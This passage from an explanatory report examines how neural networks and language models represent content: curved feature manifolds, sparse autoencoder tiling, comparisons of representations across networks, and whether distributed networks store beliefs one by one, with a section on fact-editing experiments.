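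The average activations for each number of characters in the line, from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance, although a linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest a single direction. Removing this six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count could change whether the model broke the line.

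The curve makes it easier to compare two quantities. An attention head compares tokens by taking dot products. If count and line width each lay along one direction, the dot product would multiply the two numbers, and the result would rise with the count whether or not the end of the line was near. With curves, the head can rotate the counts so that each lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the dot product then peaks just before the end of the line. The cosine similarity between the best-matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25 before this transformation and close to 1 after it. Several heads use different rotations, because a single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

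The count is approximate. Probes trained to identify it were typically off by about five characters, so the model doesn't separate 42 from 43 as cleanly as the numerals do. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also gives a reason for caution about the shape's importance. Removing a helix that approximates the curve had little effect for counts from 20 to 150, but increased the error for wider lines. Fine-tuning to match an ideal helix also left a larger error (7.3 characters) than fine-tuning on the task itself (4.6).

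### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general reason for such bending. If a value $z$ between 0 and 1 is represented along a single direction, a weighted sum can only produce a straight-line function of it, such as $2z + 1$. If the representation bends to include both $z$ and $z^2$, a weighted sum can produce $z - z^2$, which is highest at ½, and a later unit could use this to detect middle values.

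They also explain how distance along a curve can track meaning. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days from one to another. Suppose every value has a vector of length 1, and the cosine similarity of nearby values is $g(d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the values and $g$ falls as $d$ grows. For two nearby vectors $u$ and $u'$,

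$$\lVert u - u' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Two values a small distance $d$ apart therefore have vectors $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ apart. Distance along the curve is the sum of many of these small distances, so it is proportional to the distance between the values, however much the curve bends.

For dates, the two distances had a correlation of 0.97 in an OpenAI model that converts texts into vectors. In GPT-2, the years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. A logarithmic scale, $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1909. But Modell and colleagues tried this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would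 be.

O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, argued that if cognition works through the non-linear dynamics of neural networks, connectionists must accept that mental content depends on resemblance. The curve for dates seems to fit this theory, since relations between points on the curve mirror relations between the dates. The curve for years fits less well, because it resembles a logarithmic scale more than a calendar, yet presumably still represents calendar years.

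### How a dictionary divides a curve

A sparse autoencoder has only straight directions with which to describe a curve. Suppose $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1. A point directly in line with one latent needs only that latent, with an activation of 1. A point halfway between two latents needs both, and their activations add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}.$$

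Reconstructing a point midway between two neighboring latents on a unit circle takes a total activation of 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Adding latents therefore lowers the penalty on total activation, even though the circle has only two dimensions.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found the same thing in trained autoencoders. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent became active on its own arc of the circle, an effect they call tiling. They worry that common curves could use up latents that would otherwise learn rarer features. In one simulation with a single curve, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. However, autoencoders didn't tile artificial shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, as the points on Engels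 and colleagues' circles do. Michaud and colleagues leave open how serious the problem is in practice.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B. All five spread each curve over many overlapping latents. On the curve for years, for example, some latents were active every tenth year and others tracked the decade. Ideally, the same few latents would span the subspace that contains a curve and be active everywhere along it.

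In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of these latents was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Ten such latents together rebuilt the entire curve with only slight kinks, and the balance between the two or three active ones gave the position on the curve. This is coarse coding again, with latents in place of overlapping zones on a square. Anyone who looked at the latents one at a time could easily take them for separate concepts; the first, for example, might look like a concept of medium-length lines. The divisions aren't completely arbitrary, since Gurnee and colleagues found these latents in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting. They regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation.

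Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries differ between seeds because the same curve can be tiled in many ways. This probably explains some of the differences, but we wouldn't expect tiling alone to produce the superficial patterns that Gerasimov and colleagues found among unstable latents.

It is also unclear how much of a model's content lies on curves. Bhalla and colleagues call curves ubiquitous, but they mostly looked at concepts that vary continuously, such as age and temperature, using texts written to vary in little else. Engels and colleagues searched more widely and couldn't explain why they didn't find more interpretable examples. Their method may have missed some because it grouped latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by whether they were active together or excluded one another, and found, without looking for it, a curve for uncertainty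 in scientific texts.

### Categories as corners and regions

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes a proposal by Park and colleagues that models represent categories geometrically, even kinds of animal, which don't form a scale and so might seem better suited to a discrete code. In this proposal, a contrast like male and female has a direction, and a property with no natural opposite, like being an animal, has a vector of a fixed length. A category with several members forms a shape with a member at each corner, typically a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

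In a hierarchy, the differences between members of a category are at right angles to the category's vector. The earlier two-unit code for "animal" and "dog" has this structure, so a change from cat to dog doesn't alter the value for "animal". *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the same pattern for Germanic languages, whose representations form triangles and tetrahedra roughly at right angles to a direction for the whole family.

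The shapes are weak evidence. Any three points that aren't in a line form a triangle, and unrelated directions in a layer with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. The distances are more informative, because similar languages lie closer together. Even if the corners are discrete, their positions carry graded information about similarity, whereas the spellings of "cat" and "dog" don't show how similar the two animals are.

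Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces identifies concepts with regions of a space instead of points. The dimensions are qualities such as hue and weight, and nearby points represent similar things. According to *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016), a property is a convex region of one domain, such as colour, and a concept combines several of these regions, weighted differently. A region is convex if every point between any two of its points also belongs to it. According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), Gärdenfors defends this requirement with evidence about how people divide up colours and how easily they learn convex regions.

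Convex regions also arise if one assigns every point to the nearest of several typical examples. A point $x$ is nearer to $p$ than to $q$ if

$$2x \cdot (q - p) < \lVert q \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2.$$

This picks out one side of a flat boundary, and the region where several such conditions hold is always convex. But a classifier that chooses the class with the largest weighted sum also has flat boundaries, so its classes are convex regions of the last layer whatever it has learned. Work such as *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) is therefore relevant to Gärdenfors's theory mainly for what it can show about earlier layers.

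The weekday experiment is a rough test of convexity in a language model. If Mistral's answer depends only on the angle, each day has a wedge of about 51 degrees, and a wedge that narrow is convex. The concept "day of the week" fits less well, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday leaves the circle. One could keep the concept convex by measuring along the curve, but would then need a rule for which points count as between two others.

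### Continuity in language

Graded content doesn't distinguish neural networks from language, because language can describe continuous things too. "Tall" and "red" have no sharp limits, "warmer" compares any two temperatures, and a numeral can give a temperature to any number of decimal places. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) describes a version of conceptual spaces in which concepts are "fuzzy" functions rather than regions with definite edges. The meaning of "red" could be such a function even though the word itself is discrete.

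The vehicles do differ. On the curve for character counts, a small change in the count is a small change in the activation. Numerals don't work like this, since "1999" and "2000" have no digit in common. Errors differ too. One wrong digit can turn 42 into 92, but a little noise in the activation normally gives a count close to 42. (The related argument that experience is too fine-grained for concepts comes up in "Does distributed coding make neural states non-conceptual?")

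A defender of the language of thought could say that these curves belong to perception and that concepts come later. That is plausible for line breaking, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a perceptual task, but less plausible for months, because no model perceives months, and Llama and Mistral use their representations of them to answer questions about the calendar.

But continuity within a feature doesn't rule out clear divisions between features. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of many low-dimensional features in nearly separate subspaces, so one subspace could represent the weekday and another the month. People combine discrete and continuous vehicles in a similar way when they say "the fish was this big" and hold their hands apart. The word "fish" is discrete and can appear in other sentences, even though the gap between the hands varies continuously.

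## When do two networks represent the same thing?

We can easily tell when two speakers use the same word, but neural networks are harder to compare. Training usually starts from random weights, so the seventh unit of one network has no particular connection to the seventh unit of another. The networks may also have different numbers of units. To find out whether they share contents, we need a method that doesn't depend on matching their units one by one.

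### Content as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland defends state-space semantics, the view that what an activation represents depends on its position in activation space. He first described positions relative to the units, each of which was supposed to stand for some complicated property. But on that view, adding a unit to a layer would change the content of every pattern in it. Shea explains in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) that Churchland gave up this idea in 1998. In the new version, an activation's content depends on its position relative to other contentful activations and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. An activation might represent orange partly because it lies between those for red and yellow, and partly because orange things cause it.

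Relative positions can match even if the units don't. Suppose two networks have these activations for three colours:

| Colour | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| orange | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 6) |
| blue | (0, 2) | (4, 2, 0) |

In the two-unit network, red is 1 away from orange and 2 away from blue, and orange is about 2.24 away from blue. In the three-unit network, the distances are 3, 6 and about 6.71, exactly three times as large. The three colours therefore form triangles of the same shape in both networks, although changing from red to orange affects one unit in the first and all three in the second.

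### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that networks with different numbers of units can't share contents this way. If one network's dimensions are "wet" and "drinkable", and another has these two plus "H₂O", a position in the first doesn't mean the same as a position in the second. Defining a point's content by its relations to all other points avoids this problem but leads to holism, where the content of each state depends on every other state. If blue moves in one of our networks, its distances to red and orange change, so the contents of red and orange change too. Two networks with slightly different histories might then have no contents in common.

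Churchland could reply that contents only need to be similar. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, doubt that similarity could do the work we want from a theory of meaning:

- It should say when sentences are true. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is comatose.
- It should explain how complex meanings depend on their parts. "Brown" has to contribute the same meaning to "brown dog" and "brown cat", and it isn't enough for the two contributions to be similar.
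- It should explain translation. A finite set of rules can translate infinitely many sentences only by translating their parts and putting the results together, so the previous problem returns.
- It should explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, however similar the two are.

They add that any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter which respect. For example, two landscapes may look much alike even though only one has a hungry tiger in it.

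Shea replies that Churchland's theory allows for identical contents. Churchland can count contents as identical if all the distances match, even if this rarely happens, and use similarity for the ordinary cases. This answers the charge that similarity makes no sense without identity, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about explanation, because the phrase "people who want a diamond" would then pick out a group whose members rarely want exactly the same thing.

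### Colours in different networks

Churchland changed his theory because of an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, published in 2000. According to Shea, they trained networks to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, for networks with 96, 12, 5 and 1 input units, and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10.

The input codes differed a great deal. The 96-unit version, as Shea describes it in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, encoded the light that each sample reflected at 12 wavelengths, with each reading scaled from 0 to 255 and written as eight binary digits. In this code, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so two almost identical readings can differ on all eight units.

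Once a network classified most of the samples correctly, Laakso and Cottrell recorded its hidden activations for all 627. They measured the distance between the activations for each of the 196,251 pairs of samples and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart. They compared the rankings of different networks on a scale from −1 for a perfect mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. Networks with at least three hidden units scored highly in every comparison, whatever their input code or number of units. The same comparison between input layers didn't give high scores, so the networks hadn't simply copied the arrangement from their inputs.

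This is good evidence that networks with different numbers of units can share an arrangement. Fodor and Lepore could still say that sharing an arrangement isn't the same as sharing content, and they did deny that Laakso and Cottrell's test preserves content. Suppose one network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, and another does the same with seven musical notes. All the distances match, even though the two networks represent different things.

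Churchland can answer this with the second part of his theory, since Mondays and musical notes have different causal relations to the networks. Laakso and Cottrell's test also depends on such relations, because it pairs a point in one network with the point in the other that the same colour sample produced. But then it isn't clear why the arrangement should matter to content. If the causes of an activation determine that it represents red, two networks could both represent red while placing it at different distances from blue. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón objected similarly in 2003 that networks with the same contents in different arrangements would score low on the test.

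### Clusters as vehicles

Shea accepts this objection and holds that the arrangement determines which vehicles a network has, not what they represent. After training, the activations that different samples produce in a hidden layer often fall into clusters, and Shea proposes that these clusters are the vehicles.

We find the clusters by presenting the training samples that the network classifies correctly and grouping activations that lie close together. A cluster represents a property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. In NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text, the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although its outputs were individual speech sounds. If a new consonant landed in the vowel cluster, the network would misrepresent it as a vowel.

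Clusters matter because nearby activations tend to have similar effects on the next layer, as in coarse coding. This helps explain how a network can be right about samples it has never seen, provided they have the relevant property and fall into an existing cluster. Shea suggests that distances between activations could be adjusted to reflect their effects on the next layer. If that layer responds only to values above 1, for example, the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 matters more than the difference between 1.1 and 3.

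Fodor and Lepore's argument about dimensions fails on this account, because a single unit needn't represent anything. In the 96-unit colour code, each unit holds one digit of a longer number. Our three-unit network has an extra unit but no extra colour. The account also avoids most of the holism. If blue moves a little further from red, the red cluster still represents red. But a new cluster could change which properties are distinctive of the old ones, so some dependence remains.

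How to apply this to language models is less clear. A cluster in one of Shea's networks carries a complete message, such as "this sample is a vowel", with no separate parts for the sample and for being a vowel. Networks could therefore share these contents even if they couldn't recombine them. Shea doesn't extend the account to concepts. In a language model, an activation usually contains many features at once, so each common combination might form its own cluster. Shea allows for clusters that are sums of other clusters and suggests treating the components as the basic vehicles, but he recognizes that this brings back the problem of choosing a decomposition.

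### Do models converge?

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare models with brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out how hard it is to match a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. Their method, like Laakso and Cottrell's, instead compares how each system arranges the same stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that if the noise is equal in all directions, the distances between activations determine what information any linear readout could extract.

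In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, according to which different models are converging on a shared representation of reality. One piece of evidence is that larger models tend to have more similar representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues have since questioned how robust this trend is for measures of overall arrangement, and found that local neighbourhoods are better preserved. Two models might both place lemons close to limes and chairs close to stools, but differ in how far they place fruit from furniture. That would be a problem for Churchland's theory, which appeals to relations among all the points, but less so for Shea's.

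Similar arrangements can also have different causes. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparing arrangements can therefore lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about mechanisms. For instance, if every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every shark is in the sea, a network that recognizes animals by their shape and one that uses only the background could arrange the photographs in the same way. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal the difference, because the first network would group it with the cows and the second would not.

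There is also no agreed way to measure similarity. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing methods and raises the question of what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

### The same features in different arrangements

Liu and colleagues show that superposition can make networks look different even if they represent exactly the same features. Suppose networks A and B each use two units for three features:

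| Feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| legal | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| poem | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

In either network, a ReLU readout can recover any feature that occurs alone. But a French text is furthest from a legal text in A and from a poem in B, so comparing distances will show a difference.

Liu and colleagues calculate how large this difference is for two common measures, representational similarity analysis and linear centred kernel alignment. Let $G_A$ be the table of dot products between A's feature directions, and $G_B$ the same table for B. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, both measures approach

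$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} (G_A)_{ij}(G_B)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G_A)_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j} (G_B)_{ij}^2}}.$$

Each of our tables has three entries of 1 on the diagonal and two of −1 off it, but the negative entries are in different places. The score is therefore $3/\sqrt{5 \times 5} = 0.6$, not 1.

Scores can be much lower in larger networks. If two networks assign random directions to the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, their expected score is roughly $m/(m+n)$. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this is about 0.09. Two networks that each have 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, but share only half of those features, have a higher expected score of about 0.17, even though they have less in common. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. However, independent random directions are an extreme case, and they acknowledge that networks trained in similar ways may arrange their features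 more similarly.

This is a further problem for defining content by relative position, because the positions depend partly on how a network fits its features into the available space. Some of these differences also affect what a network can distinguish. Network A can't tell a French legal text from a text with none of the three features, while network B can't tell a French poem from such a text. Liu and colleagues count it as a real difference if one network can separate two features and another can't.

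Recovering the features before comparing the networks can avoid this problem. On artificial data, Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders with access to the true features, and comparing the recovered features gave nearly perfect scores as long as the layer was wide enough for sparse recovery. Autoencoders without this access did somewhat worse, but still much better than comparing the original activations. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon and Klindt (2025) also found that scores in toy models typically rose when they replaced units with sparse latents.

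### Matching features in trained models

The evidence from trained models is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained shared dictionaries for pairs of vision models, DINO and CLIP. Each model had its own encoder into a common set of latents and its own decoder to rebuild its activations from them. In most comparisons, the latents computed from one model predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's own activations did. But the latents were trained to make exactly this kind of prediction, and there were twice as many latents as units to predict from. The result shows that a common code can describe both models fairly well, but not that analysing each model separately would find the same features.

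Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, used separate dictionaries to compare Pythia-70m, a transformer, with Mamba-130m, which compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. They searched 32,768 Pythia latents for the best match to each of 12,288 Mamba latents, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both latents were active, divided by the number on which at least one was.

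They classed 99.98 per cent of the Mamba latents as strongly aligned, meaning an overlap above 0.35. But they based this threshold on the range of scores they observed, and the best match in the whole study was only 0.41. If two latents are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means that they have about 58 of those tokens in common. Nagaraj and colleagues also had no baseline from random pairs. This matters because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often latents are active. For two unrelated latents that are each active on a fraction $q$ of the tokens, it is

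$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q},$$

which reaches 0.35 when $q$ is about 0.52. Latents should normally be much sparser than that, but without a baseline we can't tell how impressive the matches are.

Failing to find a match isn't strong evidence of a difference either. Paulo and Belrose found that even two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds can share fewer than half of their latents.

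### How much sharing is enough?

Two people can mean the same thing by a word even if they sometimes apply it differently. One might call a turquoise scarf blue while the other calls it green, but their disagreement makes sense only if they share a meaning of "blue". So it would be unreasonable to require two networks to agree about every sample, or to have identical distances between their activations, before we say they represent the same thing.

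But we can't define shared content as a high rate of agreement. If network A agrees with B on 95 of 100 samples, and B agrees with C on 95, A and C might agree on only 90. With a threshold of 95 per cent, A and B would share content, and so would B and C, but A and C wouldn't. If A has the same content as B, and B has the same content as C, then A must have the same content as C. This is one reason Fodor and Lepore were right to distinguish sameness from similarity.

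A better requirement is that both networks have a vehicle for the same property and that the vehicle does a similar job in each. Networks can meet this requirement even if they make mistakes or differ in what else they have learned. To test whether the vehicles do similar jobs, we could learn a translation between the two networks' activations on some samples and then try it on others. If we replaced one colour network's activation for a red sample with the translation of another network's activation for a blue sample, the first network's answer should change from "red" to "blue". This test is more demanding than finding a correlation between the two sets of activations, because the receiving network has to be able to use the translated activation.

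The first part is easier to establish for the colour networks than for language models. Laakso and Cottrell's labels define which samples count as red, so we can tell when a network makes a mistake. A language model's training text has no such labels for most features. If a latent for legal documents in one model also activates on tax forms, and its closest match in another model doesn't, the first model may have misclassified the forms or may represent a broader category.

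## Does a network store its beliefs one by one?

When we say Mary walked to the refrigerator because of her belief about the orange juice and not her belief about Lincoln, we treat the two beliefs as separate causes. It isn't clear that a network could have such separate causes if the same weights help produce all its answers. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like such a network, people don't have beliefs.

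### Propositional modularity

Their target is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They regard it as a theory, which could turn out to be false, and they think it makes three claims about beliefs. They call these claims propositional modularity:

1. Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else.
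2. Beliefs have meanings, and people with the same belief have something psychologically important in common. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learn that it is snowing there, typically expect a delay.
3. Beliefs cause behaviour and other beliefs, and one belief can be active while another is idle.

To illustrate the third claim, suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for him to reach that conclusion. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he relied on one belief, the other or both.

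In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) points out that the first claim needs a small qualification. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so beliefs may come and go in small groups.

Older models of memory fit all three claims. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, linked to the relevant concepts. One can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest of the network, or check whether a particular search passed through that node.

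### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, that has no such nodes. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each layer connects fully to the next, it has 68 weights, plus a constant for each of the five hidden and output units. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the other eight a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training list had ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B the same way on the same list plus "Fish have eggs".

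Both networks correctly judge that dogs have fur, but according to Ramsey and colleagues, neither has a part that represents this proposition. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also contributes to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about cats' paws played a role when it judged that dogs have fur. Network B's extra proposition has no location either, because the two networks differ in many places. The networks that store "dogs have fur" also seem to have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe, so on such a theory the people who believe that dogs have fur wouldn't form a psychological kind.

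Egan sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no discrete part that represents an individual proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition can't play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Folk psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this sort, folk psychology is false.

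Concluding that beliefs don't exist takes a further step, because a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat, doesn't exist, because nothing in the later theory is enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, though they admit that this is a judgment call. They also claim only that beliefs don't exist if human memory works like Network A, and they leave open whether it does.

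One of them, Stich, soon lost confidence in the further step. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he argues that no correct theory of reference settles when a mistaken theory still refers to something real. He therefore thinks the claim that there are no beliefs is very likely neither true nor false.

The choice of codes also makes Network A a weaker example than it seems. Scales, fins and gills each turn on two of the eight property units. Fur, paws and legs each turn on four, and fleas turn on six. All sixteen training answers therefore follow one rule: fish have the properties with two active units, and dogs and cats have the properties with four or more. A network that had learned only this rule would also pass the two generalization tests that Ramsey and colleagues report, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". The rule also fits "Fish have eggs", whose property code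 has three active units, if the cut-off for fish lies between three and four. We can't tell from the answers whether Network A uses this rule. If it does, it lacks separate states for sixteen propositions because it never had to learn them separately, whereas Henry can't work out where his car keys are from a rule like this.

### Looking for the beliefs

Some critics looked for discrete states in the activity of the hidden units, where each proposition produces its own pattern. In Network A, for example, "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last much longer than patterns of activity. Many people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern at a time.

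Perhaps, then, the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, just as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water. But the same weights produce all the network's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that, on a given occasion, the disposition for one proposition played a role while the disposition for another didn't.

The clusters that Shea treats as vehicles help with a different part of the argument, because networks with different weights can have the same clusters and so may have something in common. But a cluster can be too coarse to be a belief. If the patterns for all ten true propositions fell into one cluster, that cluster might represent that a proposition is true, but it wouldn't represent that dogs have fur.

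The philosopher Andy Clark proposed finding the active beliefs by asking what would have happened without them. Stich explains the proposal with an example in which someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash was a cause and her belief about cats wasn't, even if both are spread over the same weights.

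Stich replies that this test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and concluded the same thing. The test would then wrongly imply that his belief about the train played no part in his reasoning.

We could repair the test in a network by preventing the backup from taking over. Suppose a unit for "the butler is lying" has a threshold of 2. The belief about the train contributes 3, and the belief about the hotel contributes 0 because Clouseau hasn't thought of it. If we remove the train belief's contribution and let the network run, the hotel belief's contribution might rise to 3, and the unit would still turn on. If we also hold the hotel belief's contribution at 0, the unit stays off, which shows that the train belief made the difference. But this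 works only if the two beliefs make separate contributions, which Ramsey and colleagues deny.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attribute to Ramsey and colleagues the idea that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Forster and Saidel claim to have a counterexample. Egan describes their model as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

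The two-weight memory from earlier in the report shows how one association can be active while another is idle, even though both use the same two weights. The weights are the sum of two parts, one for each association. For the input (1, 1), the second part contributes nothing to the output, so only the first association is active.

The discrete items here aren't the distributed ones, because the parts are separate only relative to the two inputs. But the question was whether a particular stored item made a difference on a particular occasion, and here that has a definite answer. The more serious limitation is that the memory is linear and its two inputs are at right angles. A network with non-linear hidden units might not divide as neatly. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden, functionally discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics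 must show that one is likely.

### Do beliefs need separate vehicles?

Egan thinks the argument fails even if nobody finds such a code, because step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A distributed representation could have effects without being a discrete part of the network. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can say this gene causes the disease, even if the complex structure that realizes it has no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a distinct cause in folk psychology without being a distinct item in a theory of networks.

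This is a weaker assumption than Dennett's. He treats beliefs as patterns in behaviour, so no discovery about the mechanism could show that people who behave appropriately lack them. Egan accepts that beliefs are inner causes but denies that folk psychology includes any claim about how they are realized. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues instead that the everyday scheme of thoughts, concepts and inference supports a language of thought, which would put that scheme in tension with connectionism.

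The comparison with genes shows that beliefs needn't have tidy vehicles. But if Clouseau could have relied on either his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel, something in him must differ between the two cases, even if the difference is complicated and widely distributed. If nothing differed, we would have to deny that there is a fact about which belief he used, which Dennett could accept more easily than Egan could.

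### Editing a fact

Language models are a better test than Network A because they store many facts that don't follow from a simple rule, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find and change individual facts in the language model GPT-J. As Chalmers describes it, their method, called causal tracing, first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". It then corrupts the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives this answer, and restores the original activations in one place at a time to see which of them bring "Paris" back. The activations just before the output and those in a certain middle layer mattered most.

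Meng and colleagues then changed weights in the middle layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. This is roughly what we would expect if they had replaced one belief with another.

We can see how such an edit works by treating a layer as a linear memory, with a matrix $W$ that turns an input $k$ into an output $Wk$. To make the output $v'$ instead, we can use

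$$W' = W + \frac{(v' - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k \cdot k}.$$

For the two-weight memory, this formula gives the change from (2, 1) to (3, 2) that we made earlier. The output for (1, −1) stays the same because that input is at right angles to (1, 1), but the output for (1, 0) rises from 2 to 3. In general, any other input $x$ has its output changed by

$$(v' - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot x}{k \cdot k},$$

so an edit spills over to every input that overlaps with $k$. Meng and colleagues used a more careful formula that reduces the effect on common inputs. If a layer stores more facts than it has input dimensions, however, their inputs can't all be at right angles, and changing one fact will generally disturb others.

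Some edits also change too little. Chalmers notes that after a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't lead it to say "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would change their answers about Rome as well as their answers about the tower. The method also seems sensitive to particular words, since it treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A successful edit has to carry over to whatever follows from the new fact while leaving unrelated facts alone, which makes it harder to test than the deletion of a node.

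Hase and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that the layer where causal tracing located a fact hardly predicted which layer was best to edit, and that edits elsewhere could change the fact too. This makes sense because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes, even if the model originally relied on that other layer to recall the fact. Being able to edit a fact at a certain layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored it there.

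Later tests showed that edits were also less reliable than they had seemed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of about 38 per cent on realistic questions, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier work. Many earlier tests had given the model the correct preceding tokens at each step of its answer, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones. Performance collapsed when Yang and colleagues made around a thousand edits in a row, whereas people learn new facts all the time without such a collapse.

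### Taking the weights apart

Researchers who edit facts in a network start with a fact and look for weights to change. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) instead try to find the natural parts of a network's weights without deciding in advance what those parts do. They look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible.

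In the two-weight memory, this would favour the parts (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), since each input needs only one of them. Dividing the weights into (2, 0) and (0, 1) also gives the right total, but both inputs then need both parts. The method therefore gives a reason to prefer one division over another, and it can find parts that share all their weights. If it worked on a whole language model, researchers could check which components were active when the model answered a question. But Braun and colleagues demonstrated it on small artificial networks, so their results don't show that a language model has a component for each fact.

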